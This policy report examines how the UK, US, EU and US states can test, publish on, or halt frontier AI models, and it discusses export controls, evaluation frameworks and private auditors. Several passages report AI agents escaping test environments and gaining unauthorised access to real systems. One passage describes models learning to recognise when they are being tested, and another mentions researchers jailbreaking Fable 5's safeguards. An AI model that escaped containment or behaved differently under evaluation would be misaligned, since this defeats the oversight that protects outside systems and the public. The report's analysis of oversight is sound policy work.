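AISI promised to allow internet access only where testers can justify it, to restrict what agents can reach, and to monitor evaluations as they run. It also added checks that each task is set up correctly and can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had done extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring since the incident. Outsiders can't yet tell how well the new measures would contain a model that behaved like Mythos 5.

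Mistakes in setting up tests have continued. The router error in Zero Energy came to light only months after July's faulty instructions. It apparently harmed nobody outside the range, but it shows why an institute needs several independent barriers between a model and the internet, since one wrong setting could be enough to let a model past a single barrier.

Private evaluators face the same risk. Five days before AISI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment run by another organisation had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Moving dangerous tests from the state to companies would therefore not make the tests safe.

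In October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance for AI developers on securing test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. The guidance followed several incidents at companies as well as the British one, so it can't be credited to AISI's disclosure alone.

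## What can a government do if it can test a model but not compel its developer?

A government in this position can publish its findings, warn possible victims and refuse to buy the product. It needs another law to make the developer fix or withhold a dangerous model. The United States used its export controls this way in June 2026, and two Anthropic models went offline for almost three weeks. The European Union's AI Act includes such powers, while Britain's institute still relies on agreements with developers.

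### Four separate powers

Suppose that, a week before a model's release, state testers find that it can guide a beginner into a hospital's network. Four powers determine what happens next:

- Access: without it, the testers would not have found the problem before release.
- Publication: the testers can warn hospitals, and the developer risks its reputation if it does nothing.
- Requiring a fix: the government can order the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards.
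- Stopping the release: the government can keep the model off the market until the safeguards work.

A government can hold some of these powers without the others, as the table shows.

| Institution | Access | Publication | Requiring a fix | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | By agreement with the developer | Yes, within its agreements | No | No |
| US CAISI | By agreement with the developer | Yes, but officials told it to pause in June 2026 | No | No, but its parent department controls exports |
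| EU AI Office | Yes, under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes, under Article 93 | Yes, within the EU, under Article 93 |

### Britain's voluntary access

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers. The government's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is not legally binding. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said later that year that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make the institute independent of the government. As of December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have passed any such law.

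Developers still have reasons to cooperate. They get free work from skilled testers, and they can cite it when somebody questions their safeguards. In June, for example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) named AISI among the organisations that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But a company that cooperates only for the sake of its reputation can withdraw when the results become inconvenient.

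British access also depends on the American government. The US directive of June 12 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Taken literally, that included most of AISI's staff, though the institute may have had an undisclosed exemption. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the American review of new models as a preview exclusive to the US government. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the American rules evidently allowed British testing of at least that model.

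### Who decides what CAISI publishes?

CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST tasks it with making these agreements, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Promoting the American industry abroad would put CAISI in an awkward position if it found a serious fault in one of that industry's products.

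In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal. The centre could still test models and share the results inside the government. In November, an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

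The institute still publishes some of its work. NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models from Z.ai, published in June and August 2026, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain, and draft guidance for other testers. But the institute seems to have stopped publishing about closed American models, which outsiders are least able to test for themselves. The pause shows that a legal power over developers would not by itself secure publication. The institute also needs some independence from the officials above it.

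The centre has few resources to defend that independence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Some people quoted by ABC News expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but influence inside the government does not help a hospital that needs to know about a dangerous model.

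The government has more leverage as a customer than as a tester. NIST describes an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations that help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, choose AI models. The GSA could refuse to buy a model that failed or require a fix as a condition of the contract. This requires no new law, but the developer can still sell the unchanged model to other customers. A government can also use its purchasing power for purposes unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose", Gizmodo reported.

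### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

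Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners may receive the model well before the public does, although the period is often described as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a 90-day review.

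The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model, so a developer can decline the review without breaking the order. But the clause does not stop the government from restricting a model under another law, and the government did so ten days later.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations doing defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and foreign nationals it employed. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone.

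The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips to particular customers in China, but never so broadly. The reported concern about Fable 5 was hacking, which fits this basis poorly. RUSI instead connects the directive to "emerging and foundational technologies", another category in the Act.

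The Act can affect users inside the country because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export". It is still an imperfect way to stop a release, because a company that reliably checked nationality could, on the terms Anthropic described, have kept serving Americans. The directive worked as a recall because Anthropic could not separate its users in time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If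 this is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the risk, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts its account.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in the letter lifting them that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

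The government's own testing seems to have played little part in its decision to intervene. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the directive came after a report from a private company. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but CAISI has not published its own account. The government could test a model and stop it, but had no public procedure for using test results to decide whether to do so.

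Anthropic gave the government more access afterwards. It promised expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards so that the government could test them. These commitments are still voluntary, but Anthropic was in a weaker bargaining position after losing its main product for 18 days.

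### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next major model. On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

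The White House said that it completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It presented the document to selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Sources described the main terms in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. While it is under way, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems.

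The framework excludes open models, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering including them. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to another Axios story, *Scoop* (2026), from September. Officials had not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

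Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the framework will change with the technology. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might have to classify the tests, but told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right to separate the two, because a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them, and an attacker might learn from them what the government fears most. Neither gains much from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes or how to challenge it. The secrecy also discourages participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that firms that officials didn't brief may not know enough to opt in.

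On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to the nonprofit's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

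### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's handling of AI models has given the United States a de facto licensing system. He makes this claim in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, and defends it at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps together let the president determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI formally agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

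The argument has support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 26, 2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The government says the review is voluntary. That accurately describes the order, which explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, which goes too far legally, since the order never limited the Commerce Department's existing powers. But companies do not normally need approval for a product they are free to sell, so Lutnick weakened the government's case when he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

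"Licensing" describes the effect on the leading American developers well, at least in June and July. It describes the wider system less well, because the framework leaves out open models and many companies with less advanced systems, so much of the industry can release models without any review. An ordinary licence also protects its holder, who knows the conditions, and the authority must usually give a reason before revoking it. Anthropic, by contrast, lost access to its customers three days after releasing its model, even though it had cooperated with government testing.

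A company would also find it hard to challenge such a decision. A separate Just Security article on the order argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But the export controls rest on a statute, which also exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court has decided whether the Act covers a directive this broad.

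Conner worries most about abuse. In a hypothetical example, he says that without public rules, the administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model and refuse the other. But he accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Some of the sharpest critics of the June directive are therefore asking for a stronger legal power with clearer limits.

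### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission all four powers over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. It has been able to do so since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Article 93 then lets it require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that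 the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission could lose its case if the evaluation is badly designed. The Act lets the Commission hire experts, so it doesn't need a laboratory as large as AISI's, but it does need staff who can judge whether the experts' tests are sound.

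The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access, which is the main difference from the British and American agreements.

A recall under European law removes a model from the EU market but does not stop the developer from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. A developer could also respond to a difficult investigation by keeping its next model out of Europe. No case has yet shown how the Commission will use these powers.

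### The planned investigations

The first cases may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contained and tested their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

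Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market, so that the developer can find out that a model is dangerous without breaking the law by testing it. On this reading, an agent that escapes during a test before release falls outside the Commission's powers, however much damage it does.

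The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty covered nothing that happened during that stage. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape very well.

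Much will depend on which model was involved and when. If the developer was already selling it in the EU, the exemption for work before release is much harder to invoke. If the model was never released, the lawyers have the stronger case, and European law would then have a large gap, since some of the most serious known incidents have occurred before release.

### State laws without a state laboratory

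California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers without testing their models. They mainly require the companies to disclose information, and Illinois will also require outside audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describe the main duties.

| State law | In force | Main duties |
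|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws provide some of what the federal framework lacks. A state learns of a serious incident even if the developer would rather not report it, and the public can read the developer's safety framework. California can also penalise a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it may encourage companies to promise less.

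These laws leave the state dependent on the company's account. Officials can check whether a report arrived within 72 hours, but they cannot tell from the report alone whether the company tested its model well or overlooked a dangerous ability. An incident report also comes after the event. None of these laws requires a company to let a state institute test the model or to wait for approval before releasing it.

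Illinois's audits address part of this problem because someone outside the company will check its work. Their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and who chooses them. If developers select and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. A state with a few skilled testers could review a sample of the audits, which would cost far less than building its own equivalent of AISI.

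The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the fine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators more access than governments usually get through voluntary agreements. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Unlike testers who have only a finished model, people with such access can see how a company trains a model and uses it internally.

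OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different limits on what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay may do more harm than a redaction, because customers need a warning about a model before they start to rely on it. Security flaws can justify some delay, but a fixed maximum would make it harder for a company to cite security as a reason to delay an embarrassing result.

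METR may now be freer than CAISI to publish about closed American models, but it lacks a bank examiner's most important powers. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff can recommend a fix and publish if Anthropic ignores them, but they have no legal power to require one, and their access lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

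## When should state capacity replace, precede or support rules on developers?

State tools can replace rules on developers only where those rules would not bind the relevant developers, for example after a foreign company has released an open-weight model. For closed models, a government first needs a rule that gives it access. It can then use its own tests to write and enforce more detailed rules. Most people in this debate want both tools and rules, and mostly disagree about which should come first and who should do the testing.

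### Testing before binding rules

The British government has so far preferred testing to binding rules on developers. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament that the government was building expertise in AISI, developing a private industry to check AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". Such regulation binds the bank or hospital that uses a model, not the company that trained it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that after AISI's July incident, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. The American position is formally similar, since CAISI's standards are voluntary and the June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

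The best argument for waiting is that a rule written early may lock in the wrong requirement. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that illustrates the risk. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Officials can check this easily, but a model could answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass. The two percentages also don't measure whether a user can bypass the refusals with a jailbreak, which was the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

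However, a law doesn't have to contain such details. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on the most advanced AI that leaves thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to a competent authority, which can change them as the technology develops. This answers most of the case for waiting, because a duty to give testers access doesn't depend on knowing which benchmark is best. But this approach gives officials a lot of discretion, so they need enough expertise to use it well.

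In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used a historical example to argue for expertise. He said that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example supports his critics at least as well, because the Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors' jobs and gave them the right to enter mills. AISI has no right of entry, though it has far more than four experts.

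### Measuring before governing

The fullest argument for building state capacity first is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments because officials learned about AI mainly by occasionally convening experts. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation. One model was NIST's 2019 test of more than 100 facial recognition systems, which found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. If NIST ran such tests continuously, officials could see which products broke the rules, and companies would have a reason to fix theirs before the next ranking.

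They wanted governments to keep the core of this work in-house. Staff who work near policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need to know, and can reuse their tools when the question changes. They expected better measurement to speed up regulation, so they were not arguing for delay.

But the proposal covered only what an ordinary customer could buy, and explicitly ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. That was reasonable when the main worry was biased products already on sale, but it is of little use against a model that could help someone attack a hospital on the day it is released. Such a model has to be tested before release, which requires access that only the developer can provide.

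Some rules therefore have to come before the measurements. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for whistleblowers. Without these, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so a government that waits for reliable measurements before it regulates may wait a long time. Whittlestone and Clark's order makes sense for detailed technical requirements, but not for duties to report and give access, which lawmakers can write without knowing how to measure a model's abilities.

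Whittlestone and Clark warned that their proposal could also fail if a government set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. CAISI came close to this in June 2026. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but the results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article credits AISI with more influence, partly because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister.

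### Testing without powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation, thinks that testing alone leaves too much to developers. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical capacity but considered AISI disconnected from regulatory action. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release.

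The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good example for these critics. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, some of which could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer, who said Anthropic released the models anyway, asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch.

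Still, a weakness alone is not a reason to stop a release. AISI has found ways past even the best-defended systems, so a regulator that insisted on perfect safeguards would block every advanced model. Someone has to decide how difficult, expensive or rare a successful attack must be before the risk is acceptable. The MPs listed this first among the gaps, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked who would decide what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Without such a standard, a power to stop releases would be as unpredictable as the American export controls.

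The Tony Blair Institute objects to giving AISI the power, because becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Developers may well tell a tester less if it can also punish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a separate regulator, but that would only partly solve the problem, since companies would be just as guarded if AISI passed on its findings. The problem exists mainly while companies choose what to show AISI. If the law specified what they had to provide, AISI would depend much less on their trust.

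### The Volkswagen precedent

Legal powers are of limited use if the official test is easy to cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while breaking the legal limit on the road. The test put a car on rollers in a laboratory and ran it through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

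Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheating only when federal and Californian regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Researchers could expose the fraud with a better test, but regulators needed the power to keep cars off the market to end it.

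AI developers could cheat in similar ways. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from interviews and a literature review that developers could manipulate existing evaluations, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. A company could train its model on a public benchmark, for example. State testers can respond as the West Virginia researchers did, by testing under conditions the company didn't expect.

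The two cases differ in intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company wanting it to. AISI found this in newer Anthropic models when it investigated the July incident. Large fines may deter fraud, but they can't make a developer remove a tendency if it doesn't know how.

The cars were also much easier to check than AI models are. Anyone could rent one, and the researchers could compare its exhaust with the legal limit in grams per mile. Outsiders can't get an unreleased model that way. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so a low score on an evaluation may only reflect weak prompting.

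### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark propose that governments leave most of the technical work to private regulators. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and published a longer version in a law journal in 2026. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how strict they are, because any that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

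Hadfield and Clark explain how licensed testing firms could reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer of an advanced model must have a contract with one of these firms. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not make terrorists more capable of producing certain toxins. A group of experts would judge what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as methods improved.

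Companies spend billions on making AI more powerful, and Hadfield and Clark's main argument is that a compulsory market for private regulators would give investors a reason to fund the technology to control it. They doubt that governments could develop this technology themselves, even with excellent engineers, because public employees lack the incentives and support to innovate. In his 2021 paper, Clark wanted governments to own the core infrastructure for measuring AI, which is in some tension with this view. His employer, Anthropic, would also be a customer of the private regulators.

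State-built tools have a mixed record. DARPA funded hundreds of detection methods, and three of them did badly on modern fakes, partly because nobody had maintained them. But the British government wrote Inspect, and private evaluators then adopted it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. A government can evidently innovate in this field, at least when it is willing to fund the work every year.

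Hadfield and Clark acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. If only two or three companies develop a kind of AI, they cannot support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must fear losing them. The market for the most advanced models, where the risks are greatest, is close to this situation. A private regulator may also go easy on the companies that pay it. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose fatal crashes followed years of underfunded oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. They conclude that a government would still need its own technical experts to judge the private regulators, so their proposal reduces the need for state capacity but does not remove it.

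A weaker version of the idea has reached Congress. Transformer reported that the draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, whereas the private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's model could impose requirements and collect fines. Audits under the draft could still give the government evidence for stricter rules later.

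### Four conditions

Much of this disagreement turns on four conditions, which apply differently to the main uses of state tools:

| Condition | Deepfake detection | Tests of released open-weight models | Tests of closed models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful actor is beyond the law's reach | Often | Often | Less often |
| The state knows something that developers don't | Seldom | Mainly about weapons | Mainly about weapons |
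| The tool ages faster than the state updates it | Often | Often | Often |
| The state depends on the developer for access | No | No | Yes, unless the law guarantees it |

Rules on developers achieve least when the law can't reach whoever causes the harm, such as a foreign company or someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, which puts them outside Britain's jurisdiction. A government may then have to rely on detectors, better defences, and laws against people who use a model to do harm.

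Even under this condition, governments have a reason to regulate the developers they can reach. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If a state institute tests the best closed models early, banks and hospitals have several months to prepare before the same ability appears in a model that nobody can recall. They would lose much of this warning if a developer refused to let the institute test its model. Any rule on a domestic company's open-weight model must also take effect before the model is released.

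State tools have their clearest advantage where the government holds secrets. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that some monitoring relies on classified data that only governments have. Developers can hire experts, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it retained the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. But a private firm can't lawfully build a test from classified nuclear weapons designs without the state's cooperation. The government therefore has to supply the test before a law requiring developers to test for nuclear weapons risks can work well.

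The advantage is much smaller for general abilities such as programming. In its costing of CAISI's work, the Washington think tank IFP assigns few staff to such tests because industry already does them well. Outsiders also can't check classified tests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told AISI in February 2025 to test models from every country, and added that the government could not discuss the results publicly (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

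Supporters of state capacity tend to be too optimistic about the third condition, how quickly a tool ages. IFP assumes that CAISI could run an evaluation "for many years" without a major update, and so could move staff to other work. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests otherwise, since two models had already mastered the range by the time the institute published its first results.

A government that can pay to build a tool but not to keep updating it would probably do better with a few simple rules. Suppose a cyber range takes a team five months to build, as Zero Energy did. One team working half the time can keep a current range available if each stays useful for ten months, but the institute needs two teams if each lasts only three. Rules also become outdated, as the Chinese refusal quotas may, but a duty to report serious incidents doesn't need a new version for every model.

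Dependence on the developer matters most for closed models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, British MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. Access has improved since, but companies can still withdraw it when they expect a bad result, so voluntary tests can't replace a legal duty to give access.

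A British law would not fully secure Britain's access to the most advanced AI systems, because the American government can also cut it off, as it did with export controls in June 2026. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that its researchers told MPs in July that Britain couldn't count on keeping that access. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Britain would probably need both a law that binds the companies and an agreement with Washington.

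### What lasting capacity costs

UK AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to computing power worth over £1.5 billion, which it presumably shares with other users. FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. IFP puts CAISI's real budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan spread over two years. UK AISI has almost nine times as much money as CAISI, or almost six times with the loan included, and according to Transformer it has more than three times as many staff.

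Most of the money goes on staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, or about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts. Leading researchers would cost more, and AI companies can outbid any government. AISI also pays less than the private sector, yet it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay is evidently not all that matters to recruits. Its recruitment page advertises priority access to leading models and a structure that lets staff work as if in a start-up.

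Several proposals would enlarge CAISI. The most expensive, from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, includes dedicated high-security computers.

| Version of CAISI | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (bill) | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
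| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' version | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

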